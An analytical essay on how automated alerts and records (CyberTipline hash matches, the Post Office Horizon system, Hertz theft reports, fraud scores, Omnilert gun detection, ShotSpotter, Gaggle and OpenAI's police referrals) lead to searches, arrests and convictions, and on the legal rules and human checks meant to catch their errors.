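Two Supreme Court cases set the limits of the private search doctrine. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents, who reopened it. The agents needed no warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), someone received boxes of film by mistake and read the explicit descriptions on them, but could not make out the pictures. FBI agents needed a warrant to watch the films because nobody had watched them before.

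Police can generally open a file reported to the CyberTipline without a warrant if a platform employee has already viewed it. A false statement in the report's "viewed" field, like the one Lawshe alleges, could therefore remove both the need for a warrant and a reason to doubt the report.

Federal appeals courts disagree about files that software has matched but nobody has opened. Each court, or circuit, covers a different part of the country.

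| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Undecided |

In an earlier case, *Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had flagged one of an email's four attachments as a match, and NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, ruled that NCMEC was either part of the government or its agent, and that it had gone beyond AOL's search.

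Newsom argues that a match leaves nothing significant for police to discover, because a Google employee has already viewed an identical file and the hash comes from the same data that produce the picture on the screen. Newsom also argues that a computer is less likely than a person to confuse two images. Thacker replies that the employee viewed a stranger's file, not the defendant's, and that a hash is a string of characters that does not describe the picture. The detective in *Lowers* learned enough from opening the files to describe them in a warrant application, which she could not have done from the hashes.

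Thacker also argues for a warrant on the ground that labels can be wrong, but this argument is weaker. An employee who opened the defendant's own copy could misjudge the age of the person shown in the same way, and police could then open it without a warrant even under her rule. Her stronger argument is that the government must prove its matching technology reliable. Reliability is harder to prove for inexact matches, and Pan declined to extend the doctrine to them, noting that no court had yet done so.

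In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that police could open a video that Snapchat's software had matched, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant, Michael Gasper, petitioned the US Supreme Court, which scheduled his petition for its September 28 conference, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

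### What a warrant adds

A warrant requirement protects privacy, because a judge must approve before police open a private file, but it adds much less protection against a wrong label. If the affidavit only repeats the match, the magistrate cannot tell that the label is wrong. The Second Circuit requires a warrant, but says that Google's match "may well have established probable cause" for one. A magistrate who took that view would approve the search whether or not the picture was labelled correctly.

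Johnson's case shows that a magistrate may add little scrutiny. The most searching question came from a prosecutor, who asked Sullivan how Google had reviewed the files and whether anyone there had looked at them. The prosecutor then told him to apply for a warrant to view them. Sullivan's new affidavit left out what he had already seen. The magistrate thought it established probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he believed none was necessary.

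The officer who opens the file provides the more useful check, with or without a warrant. But the legal rules can delay that check. *Ackerman* gives NCMEC a reason to leave unviewed files closed. In *Lowers*, Google had opened 31 of 156 matched files, and NCMEC's employee opened the same 31. The other 125, which most needed a human check, went to police unopened.

A strict rule on opening files could even encourage police to search a home before opening the file. Justice Crawford, one of the Wisconsin judges, thought police should have obtained a warrant before opening Gasper's video. But she also thought the match and his subscriber details justified searching his home, even if nobody had watched the video. For someone like Lawshe, it would be better for police to open the file first, because that intrudes far less than searching a house and might show that there is no reason to search.

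In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit considered a Wisconsin case in which an agent had viewed matched images without a warrant and described them in an application to search Peter Braun's home. The government did not contest that the viewing was unlawful, so the court ignored the descriptions. The government also conceded that a CyberTipline report alone does not justify searching a home (*United States v. Peter J. Braun*, 2026, opinion reproduced by Law.co). The court still found the rest of the affidavit sufficient. It relied on the companies' record of accurate tips, the file name "pedomom-and-son", and a 2015 report that Braun's son had seen him communicating online with very young girls.

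The son's report was independent of the match, although it was several years old and concerned different conduct. The file name did not come from a hash list, but it was only partly independent, because adults acting out a fantasy might use a similar title for a picture that a reviewer could also mislabel. The reports from Microsoft and Google would count as one source, not two, if they relied on the same label.

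Police also rarely lose evidence because they opened a file without a warrant. Lowers's conviction stood because months and several intervening events separated the illegal search from the evidence against him. Pan upheld Johnson's conviction because Sullivan had later relied on the magistrate in good faith.

Viewing a file also does not show who uploaded it. Police in Virginia traced Lowers's account to his parents' home, where they seized ten devices and found no abuse material on them. Lowers, their adult son, had moved to North Carolina. In another Florida case, the Middle District of Florida's *Acevedo Cancela v. Judd*, a deputy had viewed videos that showed real abuse. He linked them to Edgardo Acevedo Cancela through his home internet address and an old phone number that Cancela says he had given up before the uploads. Cancela says he spent a year in jail, according to the Miami Herald's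 *Cop lied about child porn to arrest Florida dad*. Prosecutors dropped the charge because they could not prove it, but the court still ruled that the deputy had enough evidence to arrest him.

### Why companies report too much

Companies made nearly 36 million reports in 2023, 85% of them from Meta, according to Pfefferkorn. NCMEC counted 20.5 million in 2024, when it began letting companies combine reports about the same incident.

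A company can be fined heavily for failing to report, while a wrong report normally costs it little or nothing, so it has a financial reason to report even when it thinks abuse is unlikely. The REPORT Act of 2024 strengthened this incentive. For platforms with at least 100 million monthly users, it raised the maximum fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones. The act also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children.

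In the first half of 2025, Amazon made hundreds of thousands of reports about images it had found while checking AI training data. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon later admitted to Bloomberg that it had over-reported "to avoid accidentally missing something" and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives. No users suffered from these reports, but false reports take up investigators' time.

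Having an employee view every file would catch some mistakes. Pfefferkorn objects that it would overwhelm small platforms, delay reports and traumatise the reviewers, and that even Meta would need an "army" of extra staff. If Meta's reviewers had spent one minute on each of its roughly 30 million reports in 2023, it would have taken about 250 people working all year. Reports can contain many files, so Meta could have needed several times as many people. Meta could probably afford that, but the harm to reviewers is a serious objection, especially for images that others have already identified beyond doubt.

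Companies could instead review only the doubtful matches, such as those tagged "unconfirmed". This would protect people like Lawshe at a much lower cost, but NCMEC would have to tell companies which matches are doubtful. The review would not have covered his first picture, because NCMEC had tagged it "apparent".

### The abuse these reports uncover

Automated reports also lead police to people who are dangerous to children. The search of Braun's home led to four charges of producing abuse material, a more serious crime than having copies of known images. Richard Brillhart, the defendant in Newsom's case, was already a convicted sex offender. Police found a memory card in his bedroom with 100 videos and images, some of babies as young as six months. Employees had viewed the files behind most of the reports that led to him, but one file was reported because of a hash match alone.

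Reports through the Verizon service that flagged Lawshe have led to other arrests. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces Eighty Felony Charges* describes a man arrested in Arkansas on 80 counts of possession after one such report. He has been charged but not convicted.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often these reports lead to false arrests. Lawshe's complaint gave no rate for false matches and identified only one other false report. Pfefferkorn found only two earlier lawsuits under the immunity law, both unsuccessful. The small number of known cases may mean false arrests are rare, but immunity also discourages lawsuits, and few people want to be publicly associated with such an accusation.

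The known cases support continuing to scan but having a person examine the file before police search a home or arrest anyone. This check need not delay an urgent rescue, because opening a file takes seconds and police can ask a judge for a warrant if they need one. In *Lowers*, the first sheriff's office to receive the report left it unread for about half a year.

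## Accounting and fraud records that courts took to be correct

When a company's records show that money or a car is missing, police may have no other evidence to check, whereas a detective who doubts a report of an abuse image can open the file. Prosecutors then have to use the records to prove both that a crime happened and who committed it, so a mistake in the records can lead a court to convict someone of a theft that never happened. British courts convicted hundreds of people this way, under a rule that presumed the computer was right.

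### How English law came to trust computers

Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed such a record as evidence only if there were no reasonable grounds to think that misuse had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been "operating properly", or to have had only faults that did not affect the record.

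In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It considered the section impractical for modern networks and thought most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) is a call for evidence on whether to change this rule. It paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

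A defendant only has to show that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. This is hard for defendants because the signs of a malfunction are usually in error logs, program code and other users' complaints, which the company or its supplier holds. Without these records, a defendant cannot point to a fault, but a judge may see no reason to order the company to hand them over until the defendant does.

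### How Horizon's errors became convictions

The best-documented example is the Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, and the Post Office is a state-owned company. But as in Reno, the organisation that ran the software also made the accusation. In England and Wales, the Post Office often prosecuted the cases itself, because English law allows private prosecutions.

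Fujitsu's British subsidiary built Horizon, the accounting system that Post Office branches began using widely in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, Horizon showed a shortfall, so an error that raised Horizon's figure looked the same as money missing from the till.

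A High Court judgment of 2019 describes several such errors. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, the screen froze while a branch was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the key recorded the money again. Horizon counted it four times, so its records showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

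The Post Office told subpostmasters to cover the shortfalls, and they had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could continue trading. Some paid with their own savings, while others signed for cash that was not there and hoped the error would correct itself. Signing for missing cash gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting, even if it had no evidence that they had taken anything. In some cases it also charged theft, then dropped that charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. The false declaration was a response to Horizon's own figure, so the plea did not independently confirm the records. The plea also meant that no court examined the software.

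Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, probably because it includes cases brought by other prosecutors. It counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use in 1996. Convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Better detection and faulty software could each explain some of the rise. A judge who saw only one case could not have noticed the pattern, but the Post Office saw nearly all the cases.

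### What the defence did not learn

Subpostmasters often suspected that Horizon was at fault, but many say the helpline told them nobody else had the problem. The Post Office frequently prosecuted without obtaining the detailed transaction data that Fujitsu held. In October 2010 it took Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, to trial for theft. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about it, although they had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

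In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court had known of bugs and failed to mention them. The engineer had testified against Misra. English prosecutors must disclose material that could undermine their case, even after a conviction. But convicted subpostmasters did not see Clarke's advice until their appeals, seven years later.

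In *Hamilton v Post Office*, decided in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had treated the shortfalls Horizon showed as real losses and left defendants to prove that no money was missing. The court upheld three other convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's reliability. The appeals in effect turned on whether there had been independent evidence of a loss.

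Individual appeals were slow, so Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on May 24, 2024. People covered by the act did not have to show that Horizon had been wrong in their own case. The government accepted that the act would also clear some guilty people, because after so many years it was often impossible to tell them from the innocent.

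A public inquiry under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume in July 2025. It reported that about 1,000 people were convicted across the United Kingdom and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

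### Whether a different presumption would have helped

The Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69. Solicitors Journal says the repeal made prosecutions easier because the Post Office no longer had to show that Horizon worked.

However, section 69's requirement to prove that a computer was working could protect defendants only if somebody outside the company could test the proof. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the country's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. Fujitsu's staff were willing to say the same of Horizon. In the 1990s, when section 69 still applied, some branches used an earlier Post Office program called Capture. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office that there is a "clear case" that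 convictions based on Capture are unsafe. If the courts agree, section 69 also failed to protect defendants.

The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs, and to leave out what a device only records, such as photographs and text messages. Under that distinction, the presumption would still cover a casino's video but not its face match. The distinction is less clear for breathalyser readings, which the ministry would also exclude from the reform although software calculates them. One reason for a narrow reform is cost, because courts handle many driving cases that rely on computer evidence.

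The presumption remains in force. By September 2026, nearly a year and a half after the consultation closed, the government that ran it had left office, and the ministry's page still said a summary of the responses would be published.

### Customers whom Hertz reported as car thieves

The American car rental company Hertz reported cars as stolen but did not prosecute anyone itself. Police arrested the customers named in its records. WYSU's *Hertz will pay $168 million to customers it falsely accused* (2022) describes several errors in those records. Some customers had phoned to extend a rental, but Hertz's computers did not show the extension properly. Hertz also rented out cars it had earlier reported stolen, without withdrawing the reports, so police stopped the next driver. In other cases, it linked a stolen car to the wrong customer. Erin Danforth says the company confused her with a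 woman of the same name in another state, according to the television station WTHR. Police arrested her while her 13-year-old son was in the car.

Several customers say in lawsuits that they spent weeks or months in jail. A woman in Florida had extended her rental four times and was texting with a Hertz employee about returning the car. She says she spent 37 days in jail and missed her nursing school graduation. A man in Mississippi says he had returned his car and paid in full, but Hertz did not tell prosecutors. He missed a court date and spent more than six months in jail.

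Police had to take more on trust than in an ordinary theft, because nobody had broken into these cars. Whether a customer had stolen one depended on when the rental ended, whether Hertz had agreed to extend it, and whether the customer had ignored the company's calls. Police had only Hertz's account of all three. Finding the customer at the wheel was almost no evidence of theft, because a paying customer would be driving the car too.

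Better evidence was often easy to get. A customer's card statement could show that Hertz was still taking payments, and text messages could show that the company had agreed to a later return. John Ayoub, who rented a truck in Delaware, says he showed police his contract and proof of payment. They still arrested him because there was already a warrant, and he says he spent three and a half months in jail. The documents would have helped him more if an officer had asked for them before seeking the warrant.

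Hertz disputes much of this. It told Auto Rental News that the "vast majority" of the claims came from people who had kept cars for weeks past the due date despite repeated attempts to reach them. In its *Appellants’ Opening Brief* (2025), filed in a later dispute with its insurers, Hertz says that its policy on theft reports, W7-02, included an investigation and a checklist. The customers alleged that Hertz either ignored the policy or had designed it badly. *Class Action Alleges Hertz Files False Vehicle Theft Reports* describes a lawsuit alleging that Hertz told its security managers to skip the local investigation, and that several airport police departments stopped accepting Hertz's theft reports in 2016. If so, those departments had noticed a pattern that an officer handling one report could not see.

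Most of Hertz's theft reports may still have been right. Hertz said it reported about 3,500 cars stolen each year, or 0.014% of its 25 million rentals. But when real thefts are so rare, even a very low rate of record errors matters. If one rental in 100,000 led to a false report, there would be 250 false reports a year, about 7% of the total. US Senator Blumenthal (2022) also criticised Hertz over news reports that it was unwilling to withdraw theft reports after seeing evidence that a car had not been stolen.

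In December 2022 Hertz agreed to pay $168 million to settle 364 false-arrest claims, an average of about $460,000 each. These were more than 95% of the claims against it, so no court decided whether most of these customers' accounts were true. The Los Angeles Times' *Hertz to settle most false-arrest claims for $168 million* (2022) reported that many customers had recently won the right to take their cases to juries, and that Hertz expected its insurers to pay a "meaningful portion" of the settlement.

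Hertz's insurers refused to pay. Their policies covered only the part of a loss above $10 million, so Hertz argued that all the arrests arose from the same practices and counted as one loss. A Delaware court ruled that each arrest counted separately, and in November 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld the judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Top Court Deals Blow to Hertz in Insurance Dispute* (2025) concludes that Hertz probably has no cover, because none of the 364 claims reached $10 million. Few companies have paid so much for false reports, and an uninsured loss gives Hertz a strong reason to check its records.

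### Whether fraud scores follow the same path

Horizon and Hertz's rental system kept accounts, whereas a fraud score estimates how likely someone is to be a criminal by comparing a transaction with past ones that somebody labelled as fraud. A fraud score could lead to a wrongful conviction in a similar way, but the presumption that the computer was working would be an even poorer guide to whether the score was right.

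Horizon malfunctioned when it counted one cash delivery four times, and a good enough investigation could have found the correct figure. But a fraud score can lead to an innocent person being accused even when the software works as designed. Suppose a bank's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of transactions scoring 0.9 are fraudulent. The other 10% are legitimate, so proof that the software was "operating properly" would not help a court tell whether a particular transaction with that score was fraudulent. The defence would need to know how often people with such a score turn out to be innocent, and what evidence the bank used to determine that.

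A score is also less likely than Horizon's accounts to appear in court. Banks and insurers usually use it to decide where to look, and prosecutors then rely on the payments, claim forms or messages found in that search. If those prove fraud on their own, it matters little that software prompted the search. The danger is that someone records the score as a fact before the case reaches the police. Suppose an insurer's software gives a claim a high score, and an analyst who has found nothing else writes "fraudulent claim" in the file. A detective who reads the file sees a human conclusion and no score. Confirming that the customer made the claim adds no evidence of fraud, because an honest customer would have made it too.

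Public cases are a poor measure of how often company AI alerts lead to prosecution without an independent human check. US law forbids banks from telling customers that their transactions were reported as suspicious, and largely protects banks from lawsuits over these reports. A defendant may therefore never learn that an AI alert started the case.

### The proposed US rule on machine evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But software can produce a similar opinion without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face match presented by somebody who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to such a witness. *Bellin on Evidence Law's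 AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

Furman chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules. In August 2025, the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony.

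Critics thought the term was far too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that, taken literally, it would include any computer printout (WLF, 2026). Others said there was no problem yet and the committee should wait to see how AI developed. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage prosecutors to do so. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

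Existing rules sometimes keep out doubtful software evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discusses a case about messages that European police took from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service, and processed with software. The court ruled that a vague certificate was not enough to admit the messages, but it tested whether the files were authentic, meaning that they were what the government said they were. An authentic file can still be wrong, as a genuine Horizon printout would have been, so the committee's adviser considers it risky to rely on this test.

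In May 2026 the committee revised the proposal and put it on hold for further study. The new draft covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances it would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The table compares the draft with the other rules.

| Rule | What the party using the record must show | What the opponent must show |
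|---|---|---|
| English section 69, until 2000 | The computer worked, or its faults did not matter | Nothing at first |
| English presumption, since 2000 | Nothing at first | The software may have malfunctioned |
| US rule on business records | The company made the record routinely, at about the time of the event | The record seems untrustworthy |
| Revised draft of Rule 707 | The AI's methods are reliable and suit the case | Nothing at first |

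The revised rule defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably cover face matches and fraud scores. It would probably not cover Hertz's rental records or the accounting calculations of Horizon, the software behind the largest known set of wrongful convictions. The committee left out this kind of software when it revised the rule to address the complaint about printouts.

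Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to AI output. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its exceptions would let in the more trustworthy AI evidence. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

Neither solution is close. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the AI evidence project, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges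 Protest* reported.

Even if the rule took effect, it would apply mainly at trial, which few cases reach. It could still help some defendants earlier, because a prosecutor who expects a judge to exclude evidence has less leverage in plea negotiations. The draft also requires notice before trial, and under its commentary, judges should consider whether the other side has received enough information about how the system works.

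Other US disclosure rules often do not cover that information. Prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant, but generally only if they or the police hold it. If Hertz alone knew that a customer had paid, the prosecutor had nothing to disclose. The defence can ask a court to order a company to produce its records, but must know what to ask for, and a software vendor may object that its methods are trade secrets.

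## Weapon and threat alerts that leave little time to check

A school whose cameras seem to show a gun may have only minutes to check, while a car rental company can take a week to check its records before it calls the police. Companies also sell alerts for the sound of gunfire or for threats in pupils' messages, and chatbot makers report some of their users to the police. These alerts concern violence that may be about to happen or has just begun, so people can die if a check takes too long.

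### When to send armed police

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the harm of confronting an innocent person with armed police, and L the harm of failing to respond to a real threat. The reasoning is the same as for the officer who wants to avoid blame, but with harm to the public in place of blame. Sending the police is better when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a real threat is 100 times as bad as confronting an innocent person, the police should respond whenever the probability of a real threat is above about 1%. The harm of missing a threat should include only what the police would actually prevent, which may be much less than all the harm an attacker causes.

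The rule allows only for an immediate response or none, but a school can also check the alert first. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real, and count confronting one innocent person as 1 unit of harm and missing one real threat as 100. Suppose also that a two-minute check clears 90% of the false alerts but wrongly clears one real one, and that the delay adds 5 units of harm for each of the other 49 real threats.

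| Response | Harm from real threats | Harm to innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Send police at once | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Check, then send police | 345 | 95 | 440 |
| Send police at once and check while they drive | 100 | 95 | 195 |

Checking first is better than sending police at once unless the delay adds more than about 15 units for each real threat. If half the alerts were real, however, even an instant check would do more harm than good, because it would wrongly clear ten real threats. School staff who can already hear shots should not stop to study the video.

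Checking the alert while officers drive to the scene is the best option here because it causes no delay. It works only if somebody can reach the officers and call them off.

In two minutes, a reviewer can gather some independent evidence by watching the preceding minute of video, switching to another camera or phoning an adult who is nearby. Enlarging the picture that set off the alert is only a partly independent check, because the software picked that picture for appearing to show a gun.

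### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras were connected to software that scans for objects resembling firearms, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, and the software flagged Allen. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it, so the first human check failed.

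The second check worked. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a liaison from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, its safety staff decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only for their information.

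Kenwood's principal did not notice the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. That officer called the local precinct because school was over for the day.

The first police officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That wording mentions neither the software nor the cancellation. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert," so at least one of them knew where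 the report had come from.

The police department had taken part in a two-minute check that was correct, but the officers who went to the school did not receive the result. The precinct could have learned it by asking the district's safety office whether the alert was still active.

In findings published that November, Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people should receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. The district said it had trained administrators before the system went live, but it provided no attendance records, so investigators could not confirm this. The district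 accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and its police partners.

The inspector general's report found no bias in the alert, which it attributed to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, a question outside the report's finding about the software.

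The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. The district's records suggest that such a number means little by itself. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required notifying the police, which is fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags. If missing a real threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even a forwarded alert does not quite justify an armed response without a further check, and an alert that three people have already cancelled justifies one far less.

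Despite the low figure, some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that somebody needed to look at. The district and the police say the system has helped prevent "bad outcomes", but they give no details in their joint statement. The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alert from Omnilert, at Parkville High.

The four boys sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. The boys want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. Their lawyers also propose that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone.

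### Gunshots that nobody saw

ShotSpotter, a system sold by the company SoundThinking, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts to detect gunfire. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone records a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The software can calculate a location by comparing the times from several microphones. It also estimates whether the sound was a gunshot, a firework or something else. An employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

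The employee can overrule the software but judges the same sound, so this check is also only partly independent. Shell casings, a wounded person or a call from a witness would be better evidence.

In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported on 50,176 gunfire alerts that city police had received over 17 months. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%. The 9.1% figure understates the share of alerts that were really gunfire, because people who fire a gun often leave before the police arrive, revolvers do not eject casings, and police recorded no outcome for more than 8,000 of the alerts. The company's figure is probably too high, because it relies on police to report mistakes, and officers who find an empty street cannot tell whether the alert was wrong.

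Even a system with many false alerts could be worth having if it brought help to people who would otherwise bleed to death. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac found in 2016 that only about 12% of the gunfire ShotSpotter recorded in Washington and Oakland led to an emergency call reporting shots. The true share would be higher if some of those recordings were false alerts, but a lot of gunfire still goes unreported.

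A ShotSpotter alert gives a location but doesn't identify a suspect. Sending a car to look for casualties does little harm if nobody is there, but officers do much more harm if they treat whoever they find as the shooter. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited frequent past alerts in an area as a reason for stopping someone. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to an alert fired at and missed an unarmed boy who had been setting off fireworks.

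Chicago prosecutors also used an alert as evidence of murder. In August 2020, police arrested Michael Williams over the death of Safarian Herring, a young man he had given a lift. Williams said somebody in another car had shot Herring. Prosecutors said Williams had shot him inside the car, and relied on silent video and a ShotSpotter alert. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, the Associated Press reported in 2021.

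Williams's lawyers pointed out that the software had first classified the sound as a firework and that an employee had changed this to a gunshot. They also said the company had later moved the location about a mile, to where the video showed his car. The company replied that the reclassification was part of its normal review and happened within about a minute. It said the street address attached to the coordinates had changed, but the coordinates had not. Prosecutors withdrew the alert before a judge could rule on whether it was reliable.

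Even if the company was right on both points, the alert did little to show that Williams was guilty. He agreed that somebody had fired a gun at about that time and place. The alert did not show whether the shot came from inside or outside his car, which was the point in dispute. There was no emergency either, because police arrested him almost three months after the shooting.

Later changes to an alert deserve more suspicion than a reviewer's first decision. In Rochester, New York, police shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and accused him of firing first. ShotSpotter's software had classified the sounds as a helicopter, but employees reclassified them as gunshots. After the police asked them to look again, they found an additional shot. An employee who knows what the police expect to hear is in much the same position as a fingerprint examiner who knows which print the computer ranked first. The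 jury acquitted Simmons of shooting at the officer, and the judge threw out his remaining conviction, for possessing a gun.

### Software that reads pupils' messages

Gaggle and similar companies scan what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. When Gaggle's software flags a message, its employees review it, and the company contacts the school if they think the message is serious. The school usually decides whether to involve the police.

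Alert software can flag a message for threatening words even when the writer meant no threat. In August 2025, the Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in an online chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to a lawsuit, they questioned and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks.

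The school could have checked the alert independently by reading the whole conversation and talking to the girl and her friends. It had time, because she was in the building and an adult could have stayed with her. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves them little room to decide that a message was a joke.

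What happens after an alert depends heavily on the school, as figures from two districts show. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and staff dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 alerts about homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led officials to have children taken for involuntary psychiatric examinations in 72 cases. Some of those examinations may have saved a child's life, but the totals do not show how many were necessary.

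### The report OpenAI did not make

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but not told the police. This time, people criticized the company for not reporting an alert.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Software detected the account, and employees then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the standard for a referral. The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the shooter's name.

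OpenAI had already begun to loosen that standard. Futurism quotes it as saying in August 2025 that it might tell police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI did not automatically refer suicidal users, out of respect for their privacy. By the time of O'Leary's letter, a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would refer them. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the shooter's account if it found it today.

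OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how software flags conversations and trained reviewers then read them in context, including earlier messages and patterns of behaviour. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. These reviewers have more information than a school safety manager looking at one blurred image, but everything they read comes from the user, so they cannot check whether the user owns a gun or is writing a novel.

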